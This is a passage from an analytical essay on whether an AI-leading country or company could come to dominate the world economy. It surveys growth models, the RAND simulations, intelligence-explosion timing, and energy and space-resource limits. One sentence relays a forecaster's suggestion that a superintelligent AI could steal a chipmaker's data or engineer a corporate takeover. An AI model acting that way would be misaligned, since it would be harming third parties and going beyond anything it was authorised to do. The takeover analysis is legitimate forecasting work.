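Some of Davidson's readers think he overrates diffusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in comments on the essay that people copy technology at human speed. If AI makes the leader's research 100 times faster, a rival's engineers still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it is obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know the valuable secrets. Kokotajlo thinks China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

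He had made a similar argument in 2019 and later withdrew it. He had reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology has probably been enough for world domination since the Industrial Revolution, so if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The follower in the 70-year example fell further behind in wealth but stayed 16 years behind in time. If most progress instead comes from ideas that everyone can use, the lead in time shrinks. A project with 30 private ideas is three years ahead of a rival that finds ten ideas a year, but less than four months ahead of one that finds 100.

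The newer argument avoids this mistake by assuming that only the leader speeds up. Davidson first replied that rivals would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. He then partly accepted the assumption for a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. A six-month lead during that period might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But software progress must level off eventually, and rivals would then reach similar AI. If building robots and factories still took many years, the rivals would have time to catch up.

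*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI development, distinguishes two measures of a lead that are easy to confuse. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower might be six months behind but able to reach the leader's current position in two months by copying. The leader's advantage then depends on continued progress, so it matters a great deal what happens when software progress levels off.

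By that point, the leader needs to own about as much physical capital as the rest of the world combined. The table shows how fast its capital would have to double, assuming that each country's share of capital equals its share of output and that everyone else's capital stays constant.

| Leader | Share of world capital | Doublings needed | Doubling time, 6-month lead | Doubling time, 2-year lead |
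|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 0.5% | 7.6 | 3.4 weeks | 3 months |
| China | 20% | 2 | 3 months | 12 months |
| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 15 months |

Davidson agrees that a leader whose share passed half within six months could outgrow the world, but he isn't confident that capital would double in under three months so soon. Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to overlap with software growth, so that the leader is already far ahead in robots when its rivals get comparable AI. A six-month lead seems much more likely to be enough for China or the United States than for Israel, whose industrial base would need to double every few weeks from the start.

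The leader might also need help from companies that don't need to sell to it right away. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, knowing it could sell to the follower six months later. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around this by stealing ASML's data, arranging a takeover or outbidding ASML for its suppliers. Davidson replies that ASML keeps its secrets on computers without internet connections and in its employees' heads, and that its suppliers took years to produce the equipment in its factories.

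### One company against the world

If a single AI developer pulled that far ahead, other American firms would not obviously share in its growth any more than the Dutch firm ASML would. Davidson therefore also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else, including its own country.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get a temporary lead by automating AI research before anyone else, then extend that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. With AI doing almost all of the world's mental work, the company would control nearly all of it.

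The company would then need physical capital. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly output, so even spending $1 trillion a year would leave it far behind. Its capital would have to copy itself. If the company acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, and a rival took nine months to develop comparable AI, nine doublings would give the company $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

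The company has to pass the halfway mark before the rest of the world has similar AI, because producers learn by building. Once both sides have similar AI, the side with more capital builds more during the next doubling, learns more and improves its technology faster. A company that was still behind at that point would probably stay behind.

Davidson bets against this. He estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. The initial doubling time could be longer than a month if growth accelerated along the way:

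| Own-size exponent (p) | Initial doubling time that allows nine doublings in nine months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month |
| 1/3 | 2.4 months |
| 0.5 | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 6.3 months |

Even with p = 1, a doubling time of one year is too slow. But Davidson later added a note to the essay saying that his scenario started too early. The company would have the much more capable AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, which makes fast doubling more plausible. In his discussion with readers, he sketched a more likely version, with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps falling. In that version, the company succeeds if p is at least about 0.17. He would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

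A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse deals that help competitors. Its own government is a bigger problem, because officials would have strong reasons to intervene if a company could turn that much industry into military power.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson's equation makes growth depend on size but leaves out the steps by which a lead in AI becomes a lead in output. Sytsma (2026) models those steps in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organization RAND. Sytsma uses the term to mean a lead that reinforces itself faster than the follower can reduce it by copying and investing.

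The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap (x) is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The deployment gap (z) is the difference in how widely they use it.
- The hardware gap (h) is the difference in how much computing capacity they have to run it.

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that they are equal. A further gap, in ordinary capital, matters when investment is slow to respond. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps follow

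dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

If λₓ is negative, copying closes the technology gap. If it is positive, better AI speeds up AI research and the gap widens by itself. The constant β measures how much each side learns from using AI, ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use, and λ_z is negative because followers eventually adopt what leaders use. (These symbols are Sytsma's and are unrelated to earlier uses of the same letters.)

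The lead reinforces itself if λₓ + λ_z is positive or if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. Suppose that copying and adoption would each close their gap at 20% a year, so λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the lead eventually halves every seven years. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by 10% a year, so a leader can pull away even while others copy its technology.

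When scarce hardware limits how much AI each side can use, investment in hardware becomes the important feedback. With β at 0.9 and the technology and hardware gaps each closing at 20% a year, the lead fades if both sides invest about 1% of their output in AI hardware, but grows if both invest 10%, because 10% of a larger economy buys more chips. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader, although it slows both sides.

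Sytsma's equations are linear, so the gaps grow exponentially at most. These are gaps between logarithms, so when they do grow exponentially, the income ratio grows faster than exponentially, as it did when growth rose with the logarithm of size. The ratio stays finite at every date, so this isn't a finite-time takeover, but the divergence can still be fast. If λₓ is 0.5 and nothing else affects the gap, a 60:40 split in technology becomes 99:1 in about five years. Sytsma also notes that if copying got stronger as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a large but finite level.

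### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with constants drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. Between 20% and 24% of the runs in each group converged. The table gives the percentage in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which is almost exactly a 99:1 split.

| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
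|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The remaining runs were technically diverging, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λₓ, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. They took about ten years on average. In a shorter essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that some took only three years and that runs without self-reinforcing AI progress typically took 14.5 years. Investment in hardware drove 80 of these 82 slower runs. Learning from deployment drove the other two, because a shortage of hardware soon limited wider use of AI.

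These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Every value of λₓ between −0.3 and 0.5 was equally likely, so AI progress was self-reinforcing in about 62% of runs by assumption. If the range had stopped at 0.1, the figure would have been 25%, and far fewer runs would have ended in dominance.

The upper limit of 0.5 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after the follower copies its advances. On those assumptions, the logarithm of the technology ratio rises by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies 0.5 by that logarithm, which gives the same answer only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the model's fastest runs, the leader therefore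 probably pulls ahead too slowly at first and too quickly later.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested two options for a follower once the leader was five times as rich. The first, full-stack denial, slows the leader's AI research and restricts its hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each option prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one within 20 years.

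| Response | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped most when AI progress was self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it started early enough. The results only partly support Sytsma's conclusion that an early, weak response beats a late, strong one. Without self-reinforcing AI progress, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and when denial started at a fivefold gap, strong denial prevented 93% of cases while weaker denial prevented 30%.

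Sytsma's definitions of the responses also partly explain their poor results against self-reinforcing AI progress. Even strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06, so λₓ stays positive if it starts at 0.3 or 0.5. On the other hand, Sytsma assumes that the follower can restrict the leader's hardware at all. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could probably do that only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's machines.

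## How long dominance would take

The RAND simulations that ended in a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to reach it, but that figure depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the constants. Under the own-size law, if two owners save the same fraction of their income and have the same constants, the time from a 60:40 split to 99:1 is a fixed multiple of the leader's initial doubling time.

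| Own-size exponent (p) | Time in initial doubling times | If wealth first doubles in 25 years | In 1 year | In 1 month | Growth factor (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 335 years | 13.4 years | 13.4 months | 3 × 10^11 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 70 years | 2.8 years | 12 weeks | 1,600 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 36 years | 17 months | 6 weeks | 200 |

A p of 0.1 would be hard to detect in the data on firms. A p of 0.5 comes from Epoch AI's model of a chip economy, and Davidson's charts use a p of 1.

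Raising p from 0.1 to 1 makes the takeover about nine times faster. Cutting the initial doubling time from 25 years to one month makes it 300 times faster. Raising the exponent alone therefore can't shorten the takeover from decades to months. With a 25-year doubling time, p would have to be about 36 for the takeover to finish in a year, so a 1% increase in size would raise the growth rate by 43%.

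For all three exponents, a 99:1 split also requires the leader's doubling time to fall to roughly a tenth of its initial value. That is two or three years in the 25-year column but only about three days in the one-month column, so the minimum generation time that Ord expects is a bigger obstacle in the one-month column.

As with Davidson's alliance, a smaller initial lead greatly increases the growth required but hardly changes the time. If p is 0.5, a leader that starts 1% ahead reaches 99:1 in 2.9 initial doubling times, compared with 2.8 from a 60:40 start, but it must grow about 3-million-fold instead of 1,600-fold. If its wealth initially doubles in a year, the doubling time must be able to fall to about 19 hours, instead of five weeks.

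### When automated research accelerates

Most current estimates of the exponent concern AI software. They use what economists call an idea production function, which relates technological progress to research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets with more researchers, and β again measures how much harder research becomes. If AI systems do all the research, better software acts like a larger workforce, so E is proportional to A. Substituting that gives

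dA/dt = c₀ × A^(1+λ−β)

where c₀ is a constant. This has the same form as the own-size law, with λ − β in place of p. Software quality reaches infinity at a finite date if λ is greater than β.

The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.4, doubling software quality doubles the effective workforce, which is enough to double quality another 1.4 times. If r is 0.8, each doubling of quality leads to only 0.8 of another doubling, and the growth rate falls.

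*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several technologies that improve one another. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic feedback loop to the technological one. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Growth can accelerate even if no single technology could sustain its own growth. Suppose one doubling of software quality is enough for 0.8 further doublings of software and 0.3 of hardware, while one doubling of hardware quality is enough for 0.5 doublings of software and 0.4 of hardware. To sustain its own growth, each technology would need to produce one further doubling of itself, so software falls short by 0.2 and hardware by 0.6. Growth still accelerates, because the product of the two cross-effects (0.3 ×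 0.5 = 0.15) is larger than the product of the two shortfalls (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). If one doubling of hardware quality were enough for only 0.3 doublings of software, the first product would be 0.09 and growth would slow down.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This estimate is for the whole economy and does not cover who would own the output.

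### Seventeen months

The shortest timings come from software alone. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.39 and the exponent is 0.39. If software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after 16.7 months. They describe this as an illustration, not a forecast.

Their inputs come from a paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors. Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months, but as the time until AI progress is roughly ten times as fast as at the start. They assume that each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, and add up the time for nine doublings. They treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down.

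Both calculations start when AI systems do all the research, which they don't yet do. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

The estimate of r is very uncertain. One study that Chan and colleagues cite gives a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values too low for an explosion. The illustrative probability distribution that Li and colleagues fitted to that interval gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Values of r just above 1 give such long times that the average time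 is infinite.

The date depends on the exponent, λ − β, so even a precise value of their ratio, r, would not determine it. A λ of 1.40 is high, as economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.7 and r were still 1.39, the exponent would be about 0.19 and the formula would reach infinity in 33 months, twice as long as with a λ of 1.40.

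### Why the date stays uncertain

Progress also depends on luck. Li and colleagues model it as a series of ideas that arrive at random times, each multiplying software quality by the same factor. As quality rises, ideas arrive more often. Randomness doesn't change whether the explosion happens in this model, but it can change the date a lot if progress comes from a few large ideas.

| Effect of each idea on software quality | Average time to infinity | 90% range |
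|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months |

As the date gets closer, the uncertainty shrinks in months but not as a fraction of the time left. With ideas that double quality, the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected remaining time. It is seven months when 19 months remain on average, and 11 days when one month remains. Each idea speeds up all the later ones by the same proportion, so what remains is always a faster copy of the whole process. This assumes that the exponent is known. Observers who were still learning its value could become more certain as they learned it.

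Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% chance of error. If each idea makes the software 1% better, the observer needs 6.6 months on average and has about ten months left. If each idea doubles the software's quality, the observer needs 17.3 months and has less than two left. A government that needed 12 months to prepare, and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time, would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late to have that 95% chance.

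Luck could also change who wins, but this is much less likely when progress comes from many small improvements. Suppose the quality of two developers' software is in the ratio 60:40, and each developer relies entirely on its own ideas. By a rough calculation from these distributions, the follower would reach infinity first about 38% of the time if each idea doubled quality, but less than 1% of the time if each idea raised it by 1%.

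### Data, chips and robots

Producing goods also generates data, which can train AI systems to produce more. Farboodi, Koh and Xia study this loop in *Data-Driven Automation*. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation may start quickly but is slow to finish, because the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time, falling from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as falling to 10%.

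The finite date mentioned earlier exists only if capital accumulates too. It exists even when extra data has steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly, because data lasts, improves the machines already in use and makes new tasks worth automating. The proof by Farboodi and colleagues doesn't establish how soon the date would come. Wealth shares also depend on whether firms keep their production data to themselves.

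No one has measured a doubling time for robots that build robots, because no such industry exists. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the doubling time depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If each machine can build one a year, owners reinvest half of the output, and 10% of machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 40% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. If each machine can build only 0.3 a year, doubling takes 14 years. Davidson guessed that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI.

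If robots build at a fixed rate, the model is again the AK model, so the shares of owners who save equally don't change. If robots built 20% faster each time their owner's stock doubled, p would be about 0.26.

Computer chips offer the best evidence of fast physical growth. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. With p at 0.5, a seven-month doubling time would take a leader from 60:40 to 99:1 in about 20 months. But investors paid for much of that growth with money from the rest of the economy, so the rate doesn't show how fast the stock could grow if income from the chips had to cover their replacement and expansion.

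### From better software to a larger share of wealth

If the own-size law uses the software exponent, with p at 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a 60:40 split becomes 99:1 in 16 months. In that time the leader has to grow about 5,700-fold. A company worth $1 trillion would end up with $5,700 trillion, or 14 times Davidson's estimate of the world's productive capital. Wealth almost certainly couldn't grow that much in 16 months, although software might improve that much.

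An exponent for software can serve as an owner's p only if the owner does its research with its own software and keeps the results private. The owner's income also has to keep rising as the software improves, which won't happen if competitors force it to pass the gains on to customers. Finally, the owner needs enough computing power to run and test its growing workforce of AI researchers, a requirement that Li and colleagues leave out of their model.

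The exponent also changes if wealth rises more slowly than software quality. Suppose wealth is proportional to the cube root of quality, so that doubling quality adds 26% to wealth. The exponent p is then 1.17 instead of 0.39, but wealth initially takes 13.5 months to double. Going from 60:40 to 99:1 still takes nearly 17 months. The leader's wealth has to grow only 150-fold, but this requires its software to become more than three million times better.

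Estimates for a whole economy, such as Roodman's 0.55 for world output, can't be used as p either, because they don't separate p from c. The six-year singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

GovAI expects that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one. That seems plausible for a developer that keeps its best systems to itself, but the estimates of r don't test it.

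### Bottlenecks

The main economic argument for slower growth is that production depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the term "weak links" for the tasks that are hardest to improve. In their model, calibrated to American history, automation makes growth accelerate, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

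Suppose people initially divide their time equally among all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that a 1% fall in one task's relative cost raises its relative use by only 0.5%. If machines then do half of the tasks at no cost and everyone moves into the other half, output rises only fourfold, however productive the machines are. If machines do 90% of the tasks, output can rise 100-fold. The 1,600-fold growth in the middle row of the first table would require machines to do about 97.5% of them.

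This limit applies more to the whole economy than to one owner. A company with 1% of world output can hire people for the tasks its machines can't do, and it runs short of workers only as it becomes a large part of the economy. Wages would also rise as workers became scarcer, so some of the company's gains would go to the workers, who could save the money.

AI research may have its own weak link in computing power, which researchers need to test new ideas. A million AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. In their baseline model, it can do so easily. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments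 in a second model, they found that labour and computing are strong complements. Four companies provide too little data to settle which model is right, and the answer could determine whether software improves explosively without more chips.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also spreads, but slowly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will be able to do the last few per cent of tasks.

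A fixed delay before new ideas improve the AI workforce would rule out finite-time takeover, as a fixed generation time does, but one developer could still come to dominate. In Li and colleagues' model, with a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of quality eventually doubles every 6.4 months. If the logarithm of the ratio between two developers grew at the same pace, a ratio of 60:40 would become 99:1 in about 22 months.

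The timing also depends on how developers use their AI workforce. If they permanently diverted half of it from improving AI to other work, such as safety research, Li and colleagues' formula would reach infinity in 44 months instead of 17. If the diverted share kept rising, to 47% once the software was ten times as good and 85% once it was a thousand times as good, growth would be exponential and the formula would not reach infinity at any finite date.

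### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters disagree about whether AI research will accelerate at all. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that some observers see the AI tools researchers already use as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see them as ordinary tools, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that improvement over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration.

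In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put a 60% chance on a software explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one of its central estimates were guesses by five AI company employees. This is a fair criticism of the figure's precision, but it is not a reason to expect slower progress.

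Forecasts for the wider economy are further apart. Moll and Imas considered growth of 4% to 5% a year reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years, while the simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches infinite output within six years. If the leader started at 4.5% growth and p were 0.5, going from 60:40 to 99:1 would take 43 years. Starting at 30% growth, it would take six and a half years. For it to take less than a year, the leader's wealth would have to double every four months at the start.

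## How physical limits end the divergence

However fast the leader's wealth doubles, it can't reach infinity, so the leader's share stops rising when growth runs out of room. The formula from the two-actor model shows where it stops:

R^p − 1 = (R₀^p − 1) × G^p

If the growth factor G has a maximum, the share ratio R has one too.

For a resource such as energy, the limit applies to everyone's combined use. When a leader goes from 60% of the total to nearly all of it, its growth factor is about 1.7 times the total's. With an own-size exponent p of 0.5, the leader must grow 1,600-fold to reach 99:1, while the total grows only about 960-fold.

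### How much energy there is

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use in a year. That implies a total of roughly 430 exajoules. About 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach Earth each year, or 13,000 times as much. The Sun's whole output is 2.2 billion times larger again, or 28 trillion times what people use. (Counting the energy lost in power stations and refineries lowers these multiples to about 9,000 and 20 trillion.)

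The table shows the leader's final share from a 60:40 start, if output is proportional to energy use and both sides stop growing when the energy runs out.

| Growth in total energy use | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 62% | 76% | 89% |
| 100-fold | 65% | 94% | 99% |
| 400-fold (solar panels on all land) | 68% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 13,000-fold (all sunlight reaching Earth) | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
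| 28-trillion-fold (the Sun's whole output) | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.5, a 99:1 split requires 960 times present energy use. The sunlight reaching Earth could supply that, but the 13,000-fold figure overstates the margin, because only a little over half of that sunlight gets to the ground and ordinary panels turn about a fifth of what hits them into electricity. Panels would have to cover more than twice Earth's land area, so many would have to float on the oceans or orbit the planet. Fusion or fission could supply the energy instead, but would release about 26 watts of extra heat per square metre of Earth's surface, several times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

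At p = 0.1, the leader would have only a 74% share even if the two sides used all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A 99:1 split would need about 15 million times that much energy, though still less than 1% of the Sun's output. A takeover driven by such a weak size advantage would therefore have to happen mostly in space.

### Output per unit of energy

Better technology raises the ceiling by getting more output from the same energy. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 while energy use rose by roughly half, so output per unit of energy rose by about a third. At that pace, a tenfold improvement would take around 150 years and would cut the area of panels needed at p = 0.5 to about a quarter of all land. For the p = 0.1 takeover to fit on Earth, output per unit of energy would have to rise 15-million-fold, which would take more than a thousand years at the same pace.

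AI's energy efficiency has improved much faster than this. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. But data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, because more people used AI and used it for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

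Tenfold yearly gains can't last long, although their limit may be far off. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, so a different kind of hardware could extend the gains. Physical work has less room to improve, since melting a tonne of steel takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the technology. How much output can grow on a fixed energy supply therefore depends on what people want to buy, and an economy of software and services could grow much more than one of steel and concrete.

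### Shared and separate ceilings

The table assumes that both sides draw on one stock of energy. When that stock runs out, neither side can grow, so their shares stop changing. If each side instead has its own ceiling, such as the best technology that physics allows, the follower keeps growing after the leader has stopped.

Suppose that in the 70-year example each side's technology limits it to 100 times the leader's starting wealth. The leader reaches this limit in year 65, when it has 91% of the total wealth. The follower is still 16 years behind, so it reaches the limit in year 81, and the split is then 50:50. If a shared stock had run out in year 65 instead, the split would have stayed at 91:9.

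Growth probably slows before it stops. Ord describes this with a damping term, as in the logistic equation

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the level of technology, k its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. The second term is tiny at first and cancels the first when A reaches K. With separate ceilings, damping affects the leader sooner, so its share peaks below 91%.

Separate ceilings can also differ in height. Ord lists several reasons AI might stop improving early, including a lack of training data and flaws in the system that started the process. A follower with poorer data or worse chips might stall permanently at half the leader's level.

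Once everyone has the best technology, output depends on how much land, energy and material each side owns. A former leader in technology then keeps its advantage only if it has used that lead to gain a larger share of resources.

### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's second argument in the Forethought essay is that a country could use a temporary technological lead to gain a permanent share of output by claiming resources. He imagines that the United States has 90% of world output because of better technology. If it does nothing else, other countries catch up when technology reaches its limits. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before then, it keeps 90% of output permanently.

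This makes the lead permanent without making it larger. To raise its share, a country must claim more than its share of output, and Davidson doesn't settle whether it could. Other countries might resist if they expected the leader to dominate them afterwards, although a credible promise to respect their sovereignty might reassure them.

If claims to new resources depend on output through the contest function from the section on conflict, a country with 60% of output gets 60% of the new resources when the exponent m is 1. It needs an m of about 11 to get 99% of them, while a country with 90% of output needs an m of only about 2.1.

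Arriving early could also produce a winner-takes-all result, even without an advantage in size. Say two countries each send the same number of self-copying machines into space, and the machines double every year until they have used up the available material. A country that starts 6.6 years earlier always has about 99 times as many machines, and that ratio becomes permanent when the material runs out. If the machines doubled every month, a head start of less than seven months would produce the same ratio.

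Beyond the solar system, a head start might matter less. Ord describes growth there as slow and cubic, because the volume within reach rises with the cube of the time spent travelling. This means p is −1/3, so shares even out if two countries expand in different directions at the same speed. A country that leaves ten years before its rival has eight times the rival's volume when the rival has travelled for ten years, but only 1.33 times when the rival has travelled for a century. If they head for the same stars, whoever arrives first can still take everything.

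### Who may own resources in space

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans countries from appropriating any part of space, including "by means of use or occupation". It doesn't cover who owns extracted material. Several countries, starting with the United States in 2015, have passed laws allowing companies to mine in space, according to the European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice*. Whether international law permits this is still in dispute. At a 2025 meeting of the UN committee on outer space, some governments argued that such laws break Article II and others defended them, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report*.

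A UN working group is drafting principles that could narrow the disagreement. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) discusses a proposed clause under which extracting resources "does not inherently constitute" appropriation. Members hadn't agreed on the clause. If they did, the ban on owning territory would do little to stop whoever arrives first from taking most of what the territory contains.

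The July 2025 version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, asks countries to consider the interests of states that can't yet operate in space. Another passage, bracketed because members hadn't agreed on it, would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources. The principles would then not cover sunlight, the most important resource in Davidson's argument. A country could surround the Sun with solar collectors without claiming to own any part of space, though others could reasonably call that appropriation by use.

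These principles won't be binding. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a consolidated draft from September that member states still have to negotiate. Up to six meetings are planned before a session in April 2027. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on lunar missions, have 70 signatories but aren't binding either. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that neither the accords nor the treaty created a body to enforce the rules.

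Political support for the ban on ownership also looks uncertain. In September, President Trump posted a picture of the Moon with the words "The Moon is Ours", as Milovanovic (2026) reports in *Trump claims the US owns the moon*. The post has no legal effect, but a country can leave the treaty with a year's notice. That notice period would be a significant delay if a takeover lasted months, but not if it lasted decades.

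Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that whoever arrives first could set the rules for everyone else, and calls for agreement before then. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* that in November researchers proposed a moratorium on industrial use of the Moon because they feared irreversible damage to its environment. If countries obeyed it, a moratorium would also give those that are behind time to catch up. But the leading country would have the most to gain from breaking it, and nobody could force it to comply.

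### Limits on the way to the ceiling

The leader may run short of things that take years to build long before it runs out of sunlight. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, growth of about 14% a year. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use over the same period, a doubling time of more than three years. The world's stock of AI computing power, however, has been doubling every seven months.

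Data centres can't outgrow the rest of the electricity system for long. Their electricity use grew 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They accounted for about half of the increase in American electricity use that year, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The 950 terawatt-hours would be about 3% of world demand in 2030, so data centres could grow about 65-fold from their 2025 level before using all the electricity the IEA expects the world to have that year. If output per unit of electricity stayed the same and p were 0.5, two developers whose shares started at 60:40 would reach 91:9 by that point.

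A limit on the speed of construction has a similar effect. If a limited electricity supply kept everyone's growth below 14% a year, the split in the 70-year example would settle at about 90:10.

Supply delays are a bigger obstacle than money at present. The five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts delays in years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Some developers are building gas power stations beside their data centres to avoid waiting for the grid. To make the supply reliable, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. They also have to compete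 for turbines, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

These delays are short compared with a takeover lasting decades, because high prices encourage companies to build more factories. The IEA thinks data centre demand could exceed its forecast after 2030 for this reason. But a takeover that was supposed to take 16 months could face a three-year wait for a transformer near the start.

Minerals are a slower constraint. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world has about 5.6 billion tonnes of copper, including undiscovered deposits. That would last more than two centuries at today's rate of mining, but only about three months at 960 times that rate. Recycling, substitutes such as aluminium, and asteroid mining would help a great deal. Still, the economy couldn't grow 960-fold simply by making more of what it makes now.

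### Who gains from a scarce input

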